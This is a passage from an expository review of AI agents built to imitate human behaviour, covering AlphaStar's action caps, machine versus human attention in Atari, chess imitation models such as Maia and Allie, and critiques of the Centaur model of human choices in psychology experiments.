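where $a$ and $b$ depend on the person and the device. With $b$ at 0.15 seconds and $a$ ignored, moving a pointer 5 centimetres to a target 5 centimetres wide takes 0.15 seconds, and moving it 30 centimetres to a target 1 centimetre wide takes 0.74. AlphaStar's cap allows an action every 0.23 seconds in both cases. The final agent did lose some precision, because it chose targets on a grid of 256 by 256 points covering the whole map. Vinyals and colleagues note that this made it less accurate than people inside the camera's view and more accurate outside it.

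Agents that work at a computer with a mouse and screen raise the same issue. Standard Intelligence's agent learned its mouse movements from screen recordings, so its pointer may well curve, speed up and slow down as it would under a human hand. The agent would have learned those movements from the people recorded, so they would not mean that a distant, narrow button was harder for it to hit.

The cap on AlphaStar's rate of action affected its decisions only once it was rewarded for winning. Vinyals and colleagues had the clone play against copies of itself under different caps, and the chosen cap made no difference to its results, since the clone already acted at about the pace of the people it imitated. In a simplified version of the reinforcement learning that followed, agents scored 1,540 with the chosen cap, 1,536 with half of it, 1,411 with double and 1,392 with none, on a scale like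 the one used to rate chess players. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents did worse because they spent their training on fine control of units and learned fewer strategies. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun much the same: before the limits, the agent often relied on one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack, and afterwards its strategies became more varied. A limit that applies throughout training can therefore change an agent's strategy as well as its speed.

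Even under human limits, AlphaStar's style wasn't human. Another professional, Kelazhur, praised it for being as fast as the best players but called its strategies "entirely its own". Skilled players who suspected they had met AlphaStar online could often point to odd behaviour afterwards. According to Korzekwa, it sometimes walled itself into its own base, and it never used control groups, the shortcut keys that let a player select an army with one press. People need them because selecting units with a mouse is slow, but the agent could select any set of units directly.

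### What people look at and what the network responds to

AlphaStar received the game as a list, but when a network plays from the screen, researchers can compare the parts of the picture it uses with the parts people look at. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for six Atari games. The agents learned from reward rather than imitation, so the study shows how much agreement can arise without human examples.

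For the human side, they used the eye-movement recordings from the slowed-down games. The agents got into situations that the players never did, so the team trained a network to predict from any frame where a person would look. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with where people really looked in recordings kept back from training. For the agents, they blurred the picture around one point $(i,j)$ at a time and measured how much the network's final layer changed. If $u(I)$ is the list of numbers from which the agent computes its action probabilities for image $I$, and $\Phi(I,i,j)$ is the blurred image, then the saliency of the point is

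$$S(i,j) = \tfrac12 \left\lVert u(I) - u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \right\rVert^2.$$

Computing this for points all over the frame gives a saliency map, which is bright wherever blurring matters.

On 100 frames from each game, the correlation between the two kinds of map was 0.170 before training, when the network's weights were random, and 0.320 after. The correlation was above zero before training because even a random network responds to conspicuous shapes. At 0.320, one map accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Five agents trained separately on the same game had a correlation of 0.924 with one another, so they were far more like each other than like people.

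Agreement with people rose with the agents' scores over the course of training, with a correlation of 0.813, but almost anything that improves with practice will correlate with the score. The correlation of 0.631 across finished agents trained by several different methods is more convincing evidence.

In Breakout, agents trained to give weight to rewards in the distant future became sensitive to the display of remaining lives, which people rarely look at. People can remember how many lives they have left, and Guo and colleagues note that someone can pay attention to something they remember without looking at it, so eye movements alone can miss it. They therefore used a second measure, a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes an agent for ignoring places where people look but hardly at all for using other places.

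They also examined 100 frames from just before an agent lost a life in each of five games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps agreed less than usual, and in one example the agent did not respond to an enemy that people would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps agreed more than usual, and one agent responded to the approaching ghost, as a person would, but still ran into it. An agent can therefore use the same part of the picture as a person and still make a quite different decision.

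Saliency maps also have technical weaknesses. The agent's probabilities depend only on the differences between the numbers in $u$, so if blurring raised all $n$ of them by the same amount $c$, the saliency would be $nc^2/2$ but the agent's behaviour would not change. A blurred patch may also look unlike anything in the game, in which case the network may be responding to the blur. Guo and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the game itself. This amounts to building a conflict case, in which the researcher moves the ghost, keeps everything else fixed, and sees whether the agent and a person change course.

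*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a network on recorded play to produce attention maps, using the actions to infer which parts of the picture are relevant. Maps from human play were closer to the study's reference maps than the agent's attention was, though in one game there was probably too little human data to find a meaningful pattern. The reference maps are also estimates, because there is no record of which features mattered to the players.

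### Giving networks human eyes

Because people look at what matters, several teams have used human gaze to train imitation agents. Zhang and colleagues reported that adding a model of human gaze to behavioural cloning raised game performance by 115%. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) describes a method in which one network predicts where a person would look and a second decides whether to use that prediction. If so, the policy receives the predicted gaze map alongside the game image.

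Adding a predicted gaze map changes the agent's input but doesn't limit its sight. The policy still receives the whole frame, and the gaze predictor needs it to work out where a person would look. The map also gives the policy a guess about what the player was interested in, which the player never saw on the screen. Someone about to go left often glances left first, so part of the benefit may come from the map helping to predict the next move.

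Other methods use gaze only in training. According to *GABRIL*, an earlier method called CGL penalizes a network for ignoring places where people looked. This could make a clone pay attention to a pedestrian it had been neglecting. But the clone could still use the dashboard light, because CGL doesn't penalize attention to places where people didn't look. A stricter penalty that covered those places would also penalize the clone for using what the player remembered or saw from the corner of an eye.

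*CR-Eyes* (2026) comes closer to imposing the limit itself. It models a player who has to choose where to look, and it learns from reward in Atari games. Recorded human players mostly looked at the centre of the screen, whereas the agent kept looking at the upper left corner, where its character first appeared. The agent's games were shorter, which may explain some of the difference. It learned which object on the screen was its own character but still played badly. In one scene, its character was in the top left corner while its gaze rested on an empty area at the middle right.

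## Chess: predicting human moves and modelling human thinking

Chess removes most of the differences between agents and people that complicate comparisons in video games. Both players see the whole board, so an agent has no hidden units to read from the game's internal data. A network can receive the exact position of every piece, and moving a piece takes no skill with a mouse. The main remaining difference is computation, meaning how a player gets from a position to a move. Some differences in information also remain, because a human player knows the earlier moves and the time left on the clock, and many chess networks receive neither.

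### Maia and its successors

Ordinary chess programs, called engines, search for the strongest move by working through possible continuations and judging where they lead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether engines could predict the moves people play. They used games from Lichess, a free website that records every move and gives each player a rating, which averages about 1,525. For each of nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, they set aside 10,000 games. They dropped the first ten half-moves, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, leaving about 500,000 positions per band.

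Stockfish, the leading chess engine, predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' at all 15 search depths tested. The stronger versions, which searched deeper, were better predictors at almost every level of player, so the best version for predicting a weak player was far stronger than that player. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched more human moves, but each version predicted weak and strong players about equally well. Weakening an engine therefore makes it win less without making its mistakes resemble a weak player's.

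Their program, Maia, uses the same kind of network as Leela. They trained it by behavioural cloning on human games, with a separate network for each of nine rating bands, and let the network choose moves without search. Maia matched more of the human moves than either engine, and each network was most accurate near the rating it was trained on.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with one that receives the players' ratings as input. Allie, from Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treats a game as a text in which the moves are the words. The latest of the Maia programs is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built on a network that handles each of the 64 squares separately. Monroe and colleagues give results for all of them on the same 884,049 positions from blitz games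 (three to eight minutes per player):

| Program | Weights | Sees earlier moves | Searches | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | no | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | yes | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | yes | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | yes | 55.9% |
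| Maia-3 | 79 million | yes | no | 57.1% |

The figure for the first Maia may be a little low, because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe a network that took in the recent history of the game. Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when it received the previous seven positions in addition to the current one, but extending this to 31 previous positions brought no significant further gain. A perfect player would have almost no use for this history, but it helps predict people's moves because it reveals the plans they are following.

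Players with the same rating choose different moves, so no predictor could reach 100%, and the matching rate can even favour the worse copy. Suppose players choose among three moves 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A program that always plays the favourite matches half of them. A program that draws its moves in exactly the human proportions matches only

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%,$$

although it is the better copy.

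### How people find a move

Psychologists have studied chess players since the 1890s. *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents*, Rautureau's master's thesis at UCLouvain, reviews this work and discusses what it implies for programs. Adriaan de Groot published the classic study in 1946. His players reported looking five or six moves ahead on average, and stronger players didn't look significantly further than weaker ones. The players considered only three or four of the thirty or so moves that the rules usually allow. Experts seem to be better mainly at picking those few candidates, which they then check by searching ahead.

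How experts perceive a position may explain how they choose a move. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Experts did much better than novices on positions from real games but lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The usual explanation is that experts remember a position as a small number of familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. Later experiments gave similar results in Go and Othello, but not in the African games Bao and Awele, where players have fewer legal moves and rely more on search.

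In 2023, however, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported that better players plan more deeply in a simpler game, a version of four-in-a-row on a small board. They estimated planning depth by fitting a search model to the players' moves, whereas de Groot relied on what players told him. Both results could also be right if judging candidate moves well matters more in chess and calculation matters more in a game with few plausible moves.

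### Answering in one pass

Maia's network runs once per position, which could resemble the part of human thinking in which a few candidate moves come to mind. It doesn't obviously resemble the checking that follows, in which a player imagines a move, then the reply, and sometimes goes back and starts again. A network might still look ahead within its single pass, and researchers have found signs of this in a network from the Leela project. But the number of layers is fixed, so the network can't do more computation on harder positions.

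*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about how such a network makes human mistakes. The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. They then tested whether the low setting removes information from the network. For each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from the network's internal numbers. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between settings.

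The network's last layer turns the internal numbers into scores for moves. Jiao and colleagues retrained only this layer, which holds 8.2% of the weights, separately for each of 71 concepts. With ratings below 1200 as input, Maia-2 originally found the best move in 14.4% of these positions, and retraining the last layer raised this to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on internal numbers produced at the highest rating, the network still found the best move in 80.0% of positions at the lowest rating. So the internal numbers already contained the information needed for a better move when the network predicted the blunder.

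A beginner who leaves the queen where a bishop can take it has usually not noticed the bishop. Maia-2 at its low setting makes the same move even though the threat is represented in its internal numbers, which looks like a similar mistake with a different cause. But Jiao and colleagues didn't test beginners, and some may see a threat and misjudge it. They also chose positions in which the network was already capable of the best move, so the result may not hold for every mistake it copies. The concepts they studied can all be read off the current board, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with plans several moves long.

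### The average player

Maia is trained on games from thousands of people, and the policy it learns is an average of theirs. Rautureau warns that such an average may match nobody, and compares it to a crowd voting on every move. Suppose half the players in a rating band always attack and the other half always defend, and a game offers ten chances to do either. A model trained on their games that sees only the current position attacks half the time at each chance. On average, it makes the same choice all ten times in only one game out of 512, while every real player does so in every game.

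It helps here if the clone is given the game's history. After its first attacking move, it will then predict more attacks, because the recorded players who began this way went on attacking. The same inference misled the clone at the fork in the corridor, which treated its own random turn as evidence of where the crate was. In chess the inference does no harm, because there is no fact about the world to get wrong, and the clone settles into one style.

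A crowd's most common move can also be better than most of the crowd's moves. If each player blunders once in ten moves, but in different positions, the most common move is never a blunder. This might be one reason why Maia performed at a 1251 rating against human Lichess players rated about 1100 in a test by Zhang and colleagues.

Rautureau measured how much moves vary in Lichess games from 2017. The pooled moves of a rating band varied much more than individual players' moves did on average. Some of that difference comes from small samples. If everyone chose between two moves by tossing a coin, players with four games in a position would have an entropy of 0.78 bits on average, and the pooled games would have 1 bit. He also designed a test of whether an agent's play falls within the range of real players, but it labelled at least 58.67% of the real players as outliers, so he couldn't use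 it.

Networks trained further on one person's games give better evidence that individuals differ systematically. According to *Matilda* (2026), this extra training raised the matching rate by 4 to 5 percentage points in earlier work, but it took at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 the general network was often better. The 4 to 5 point gain is ten times the gain from Maia to Maia-2. A newer method, described in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), starts from known players with a similar style. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) report in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* that it needs as few as 20 games. So some of the apparent randomness within a rating band comes from differences between players.

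### Programs that search under human limits

Rautureau separates behavioural alignment (behavioural resemblance) from cognitive plausibility, the degree to which a program's methods could realistically be compared to what a brain does. A search that visits a dozen positions is more plausible than one that visits millions. He thinks people have to judge plausibility case by case, because nobody has a complete theory of thinking. He finds no conclusive evidence that behavioural alignment requires a plausible process, or that a plausible process is enough to produce it. Maia is his example of alignment without any attempt at plausibility.

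He then took the opposite approach and tried to give search programs human limits. He started with Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of positions in memory. It repeatedly follows a promising branch, adds a new position, plays the game out from there largely at random, and records who won. Engines usually store many thousands of positions, more than any person could remember.

One of Rautureau's changes was a search on two levels. Whenever the program adds a position to its small permanent tree, it runs a temporary search from that position and keeps only the result. With room for 100 positions on each level, it can play out 100 × 100 = 10,000 games while storing only 200 positions. The other change was to reuse the memory used by positions that the search hadn't visited for a while. Rautureau tested both changes on Atari Go, a simplified form of Go, on a 9 by 9 board against a standard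 program that stored 10,000 positions and simulated 10,000 games per move. The two-level search equalled the standard program with 200 stored positions, and the two changes together did so with 120, or 1.2% of the original number.

These programs use less memory than the original but no less calculation, since they still play out thousands of games for each move. Rautureau acknowledges that even 120 positions is far from realistic for a person, and that random playouts are too.

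He also tried to make the search selective, as de Groot's players were. His method, entropy pruning, turns the average results of the candidate moves into probabilities $p(a)$ and keeps a move only if

$$-\log_2 p(a) \le H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities. If four moves have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, then $H$ is 1.72, the values on the left are 1.32 and 3.32, and the last two moves drop out. If all four are equally good, all of them stay. At its best setting, this won 48.4% of games against an ordinary tree search, which is no better and no worse within the margin of error. Rautureau then added a rule that ended the search once one move was far enough ahead, to imitate people who settle for a good enough move. The program got weaker the more readily it stopped, and its win rate fell from 49.2% to 3.1%.

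An expert can stop searching early because the first moves they consider are usually good. Rautureau's programs had no trained network to suggest moves, so they had to use simulation to find the good moves that an expert sees at a glance. He did not compare any program's moves with human moves, and he leaves it to later work to test whether a more plausible process gives more human-like play.

### Thinking time and the clock

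Allie combines a search with a network trained to imitate human players, and it has been tested against people. The network learned from 91 million games to predict a person's move, how many seconds the person would think, and who is likely to win. The correlation between its predicted thinking times and the real ones is 0.697, so the predictions account for about half of the variation.

This makes Allie more human-like to play against, but the thinking time is one more recorded behaviour that the network imitates. The network does the same calculation whether it outputs a thinking time of one second or twenty. Pylyshyn criticised theories that get response times from an equation added for the purpose, and his criticism applies to Allie. Players also complained that Allie sometimes paused for a long time when there was only one reasonable move.

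Zhang and colleagues then made the predicted time determine how much the program searches. In a position $m$, Allie runs

$$N = \lfloor c \cdot t(m) \rfloor$$

simulations, where $t(m)$ is the predicted human time and the constant $c$ makes the average 50. They let several versions play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, the version without search performed at 2136, the version with 50 simulations for every move at 2318, and the version that followed human thinking times at 2528. The two searching versions did the same amount of calculation on average, so the gain seems to come from calculating where people would stop to think. This is a partial resemblance in process. Allie spends its effort in roughly the same places as people, but what it does there is still a tree search, and nobody has checked whether it considers the same few moves.

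The clock also affects which moves people play. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two networks, only one of which received the remaining time, the time limits and the pace of recent moves. Without this information, a network averages over players with plenty of time and players with little. People's moves lose 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) on average when they have over half their time left and 136 when they have under 5%. The network without the clock played slightly worse than people at first and 14.9 centipawns better than them at the end. The one with the clock stayed within a few centipawns of people throughout.

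Dziwniel and Lu also changed the clock while keeping the board the same. In positions where players had under 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and the network that received the clock as an input blundered on 11.4%. When they set the clock input to show plenty of time, the network blundered on 9.0%. The network therefore responds to the clock, as people do. But a person with four seconds left plays badly because there is no time to think, whereas the network does the same amount of computation however much time is left and outputs moves like those of a hurried player.

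A high matching rate is good evidence that a network will predict the moves of players like those it trained on, in similar games. Maia-3 trained on blitz games with the final time scrambles left out. It matched 57.5% of moves on positions of that kind from May 2026, and 55.5% on a set that included time scrambles and other speeds. Dziwniel and Lu's larger network, which had trained on time scrambles and other speeds, matched almost five percentage points more moves than Maia-3 when players had under 5% of their time left.

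The rate gives much less evidence about how the player found the move. Adding a search to Allie raised its matching rate from 55.7% to 55.9%. The same change, with thinking times to guide it, was worth 392 rating points against opponents rated about 2500. By the standard rating formula, a player $d$ points weaker than the opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}},$$

which is about 9% for a gap of that size. Two programs that match people's moves almost equally often can therefore differ in whether they look ahead at all, and one of them would lose nearly every game to the other.

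## Centaur: removing the information people used

Psychologists know exactly what information each participant in an experiment received and which parts of it the task requires. A researcher can therefore test an imitation agent that predicts participants' choices by deleting something a person would need to do the task and having the agent predict the same recorded choices again. If its predictions become no better than guessing, it depended on the deleted information. If they are still good, the agent can predict the choices from something else in its input.

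Researchers had already tested programs that answer multiple-choice questions about a text by removing the text. The option "All above choices are correct" is often the right one, so a program that learns to favour it can do better than chance without the text. Liu and Ding (2025) applied this kind of test to Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*

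### A language model trained on experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from the records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text and called the collection Psych-101. One transcript describes two slot machines, B and C, then lists each choice the participant made and the points it earned.

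They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They left those weights unchanged and added small trainable parts, equal to 0.15% of the original weights. Training adjusted these parts to predict each choice from all the text before it, and errors on the rest of the text didn't count. This is behavioural cloning with text as the observation. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, write what such a model learns as

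$$P(C_{t+1} \mid C_{1:t},\; F_{1:t},\; S_{1:t+1},\; I).$$

Here $C$ stands for the participant's choices, $F$ for the feedback on past choices, $S$ for the stimuli (everything the participant was shown, including the current question), and $I$ for the instructions. The agent therefore has a complete record of the participant's earlier choices when it predicts each new one.

### New participants and new tasks

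Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama without the extra training and with 14 cognitive models, small models that psychologists and statisticians wrote for particular kinds of task. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

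| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average gain of 0.13 means that it typically gave the recorded choice about 1.14 times as much probability as the cognitive models did. This is a small effect relative to how much the scores vary from choice to choice (a Cohen's d of 0.18).

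The new cover story was for the two-step task. In the usual version, participants choose one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. They then choose one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets but kept the rules, so Centaur could use what it had learned about the task. The slot machines with three options were a bigger change, because the slot-machine experiments in the training data had either two options or more than three. The cognitive model did badly there, judged against the score of 1.10 for guessing among three options, but Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a task with two.

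Logical reasoning was a new subject for Centaur, though there it was compared only with Llama. Binz and colleagues also tried six further kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur did better than Llama in all six, but the difference was not statistically significant in one, which involved a long sequence of decisions.

### Response times and brain activity

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on measurements other than choices. According to Hick's law, people take longer when their response is less predictable,

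$$T = a + bH,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the response and $a$ and $b$ are constants. They calculated $H$ from Centaur's probabilities and used it to predict nearly four million response times. The resulting statistical model accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 75% using Llama's probabilities and 77% using the cognitive models'. These percentages include variance that the statistical model attributes to differences between groups, such as slow and fast participants, so the comparison means more than the 87% itself.

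Da Pelo and colleagues object that the entropy is calculated from the choice probabilities alone. Any model that predicted those probabilities perfectly would therefore do equally well on response times, however it worked. The result confirms that Centaur predicts choices well but gives no independent evidence about how it makes its predictions.

The brain-imaging analysis used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. Binz and colleagues took the internal numbers from one of Centaur's layers before each choice and after each piece of feedback. For each participant and brain region, they fitted a separate linear regression to predict activity from these numbers, then tested it on a part of the scan left out of the fitting. Centaur's internal numbers predicted activity better than Llama's at every layer. The highest correlation was about 0.37, which corresponds to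 14% of the variance.

In a second analysis, of five people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation was 0.007 higher than Llama's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013. The difference was not significant in any single layer.

Orr and colleagues argue that a correlation of this kind mostly reflects the task, which affects both the brain and the model. A model that better predicts which button someone will press should also better predict activity in the part of the brain that moves the finger. Centaur's results support this reading, since its predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, and Binz and colleagues point out that the participants pressed the buttons with their right hand.

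Da Pelo and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to write down an activity level for each of 14 brain regions after every choice. The models' patterns across regions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.93 with the measured ones. But the prompt contained an example of such a pattern, and if some regions are always more active than others in this task, copying the example every time would also give a high correlation. As Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations measure something different from Centaur's 0.37, so they show only that some kinds of correlation with brain activity are easy to get.

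### Predicting a choice from the one before

People in these experiments often repeat their previous choice, and a model can use that alone to predict what they do. In an invented example, players choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Once they have some experience, they choose the better machine 85% of the time. They switch one time in 17 after choosing the better machine and one time in three after choosing the worse one. Overall, they repeat their previous choice 90% of the time, so a model that always predicted a repeat would be right 90% of the time.

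A program that knows nothing about slot machines can give the previous choice a probability of 0.9. Its average negative log-likelihood is

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.33.$$

| What the program uses | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| Which machine is better | 0.42 |
| The previous choice | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.29 |

The program that only repeats does better than the one that has information about which machine is better. Deleting the instructions, the machines and the payouts would not affect it. But if it played by itself, it would choose each machine half the time and win 50% of its turns, while the players won 71%.

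Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in people's sequences of choices. In some experiments, Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive models even when it received no task. In others, it did worse than those models without the earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues found a similar result in their supplementary analysis. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later, they estimated a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach from the question alone. Centaur scored well above this ceiling, which is possible because it also received the participant's earlier answers. When they had it predict each answer separately, it only matched the cognitive models, at roughly half the ceiling.

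A participant's earlier choices can reveal something real about them, such as a dislike of risk, so using those choices isn't necessarily a mistake. But participants don't consult a list of their past answers to find out what they like, and having the list gives Centaur an advantage over the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, so in the gambling experiment Centaur could adapt to each person while the cognitive model described the average participant. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately.

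### Three ways of removing the task

Liu and Ding tested Centaur on the four tasks in which it had captured human choices best. One of them is a gardening task, in which participants learn which trees grow well in which garden. The transcript describes each tree, the key the participant pressed, the points received, and the points they would have received for planting the tree. Liu and Ding changed the input in three ways:

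| Condition | What Centaur received | Tasks in which it did better than the cognitive models |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | The stimuli, choices and feedback | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | An order always to output "J", then the stimuli, choices and feedback | 4 of 4 |
| Choice tokens only | The list of keys the participant had pressed | 2 of 4 |

The misleading instruction told Centaur to output J whenever it reached the symbol that marks a choice, whatever came before or after. Some press reports misdescribe this instruction. In both conditions that kept the stimuli, Centaur did better than Llama in two of the four tasks.

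Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that understood the task would drop to chance without the information people used, and would always answer J when told to. They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But in every task, Centaur predicted choices significantly better with the original input than in any of the three conditions. They took this as a sign that it is still sensitive to context, and added that the original input may have helped simply because it resembled the training data.

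The results with choice tokens alone are the strongest evidence of a shortcut. No person could do the gardening task from a list of keys, so Centaur must have used something different from what the participants used in those two tasks. But Centaur may still use the trees when they are there. In the slot-machine example, a program that uses both the machines and the previous choice scores 0.29. Without the machines, it uses only the previous choice and scores 0.33, still better than the 0.42 of a model given only the task. A program that never used the machines would score 0.33 with or without them. Centaur's results look more like those of the program that uses both.

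Removing the instructions is a weaker test, because the rest of the gardening transcript reveals most of the rules. A person who read a few dozen trials could work out what the participant was trying to do.

The misleading instruction creates a conflict case, but the score doesn't quite measure what Liu and Ding want to know. The recorded participants were never told to press J, and the transcript shows them pressing other keys too. Centaur learned to predict the person in the transcript, which it does best by disregarding the order. A person who read the same order at the start of an experiment might well have pressed J every time. Finding out whether Centaur responds to instructions as people do would require giving the same instruction to new participants and comparing their choices with Centaur's.

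### Removing one kind of information at a time

Oh and Gobet separated the possible shortcuts more carefully. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights. They call the strongest form of the shortcut hypothesis history sufficiency. It holds that the earlier choices contain everything that matters for predicting the next one,

$$C_{t+1} \perp \{I, S, F\} \mid C_{1:t},$$

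so a model could ignore the instructions, stimuli and feedback without losing accuracy. Under a weaker form, format sufficiency, the model needs the usual arrangement of sentences in order to find the choices but doesn't use what the sentences say.

To test this, they replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders in about thirty experiments, but kept the sentences and the choices. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so these models could not predict well from the choices and the format alone.

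They also shuffled the order of trials in two experiments. The models' predictions hardly changed where the trials were independent, and got worse where each trial depended on the participant's earlier responses. A model that uses the structure of the task should behave this way.

The results don't contradict those of Liu and Ding, who tested on four tasks whether Centaur could still outperform the cognitive models. A model can lose most of what it has learned and still do better than a weak cognitive model. The drop below chance also shows a general problem with removal tests. A model that had only lost information could give every option the same probability and score at chance. To score lower, it must make confident wrong predictions, which suggests that the placeholders distorted the models' predictions as well as removing information. A fall in accuracy may therefore overstate how much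 a model relied on the missing part. Good predictions after removal may also come from a cue that the model hardly uses when the input is complete.

Oh and Gobet compared models of different sizes and found that one with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. On eighteen experiments from outside the training collection, the larger models were clearly better, but only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one. High scores on new participants in familiar experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will predict choices in an unfamiliar experiment.

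### Centaur making its own choices

In all these tests, Centaur predicts the next choice after a history that a person created. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur do the tasks itself, with its own earlier choices as the history. In the horizon task, which measures how much people explore when choosing between two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and the two explored to a similar degree. In the two-step task, Centaur's mixture of strategies was similar to people's.

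Another test used a game in which participants predict the moves of other people and of an artificial player. Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player's 35% of the time. The original participants also found the artificial player harder to predict. The 64% comes from this one game, though Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* presents it as Centaur's best accuracy across a series of experiments.

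*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results from three tasks. In the first, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 turns. Centaur predicted the choices of a standard learning model, used in place of people, better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, as a program that only repeats itself would. Llama adapted more convincingly.

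In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur didn't show this effect. This conflicts with what Binz and colleagues found. The two teams measured exploration differently, but the disagreement seems unresolved. The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. In this test, participants have to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur kept using old rules and lost track of current ones much more often than people do, and a model written for the task also made better predictions.

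These failures matter to researchers who want to use Centaur in place of participants, as *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes. The paper describes data from models like Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour. Whether that is true for a given experiment depends on how Centaur behaves when it responds to its own choices, which the prediction scores don't measure.

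### The ascription fallacy

Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring shared cognition from matching behaviour the ascription fallacy. Someone commits it by concluding that a model computes as people do because it performs as they do, and then explaining the model's outputs with the theory that explains the human ones. The conclusion doesn't follow, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Centaur's match with people is especially weak evidence of a shared process, because training adjusted the model until its outputs resembled people's choices, which would tend to produce a good match whether or not the process was human-like. Good predictions in experiments unlike the training data are stronger evidence, since the training did not aim at them directly.

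To show that a score like Centaur's can come from something nobody would call human thinking, Da Pelo and colleagues tried five general-purpose language models on the two-step task without training them on people's choices. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. They conclude that Centaur's fit is not unique, but the comparison has a serious weakness. The models could look up a file that listed, for each trial, where each spaceship would fly and which aliens would give treasure, which participants learn only after choosing. When the team withheld the outcomes, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69. The experiment shows that a score close to Centaur's can come from information no participant had when choosing, but not that an ordinary language model could equal Centaur with the information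 Centaur receives.

They also scored Centaur against four requirements that they derived from theories of how people do the two-step task. It met one, keeping information available between the two steps. It failed the limited-memory requirement because everything in its input stays available. They also judged that it doesn't learn from each outcome, because its weights don't change during a session. This judgment is debatable, since a language model can adjust its predictions to feedback in its input without changing its weights.

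Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur has none of the basic limits on human thinking. According to a news story in *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in their tests, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. Orr and colleagues explain that some transcripts give response times as text, so Centaur's "response time" is just more text that it predicts and is unrelated to how long it actually takes to respond.

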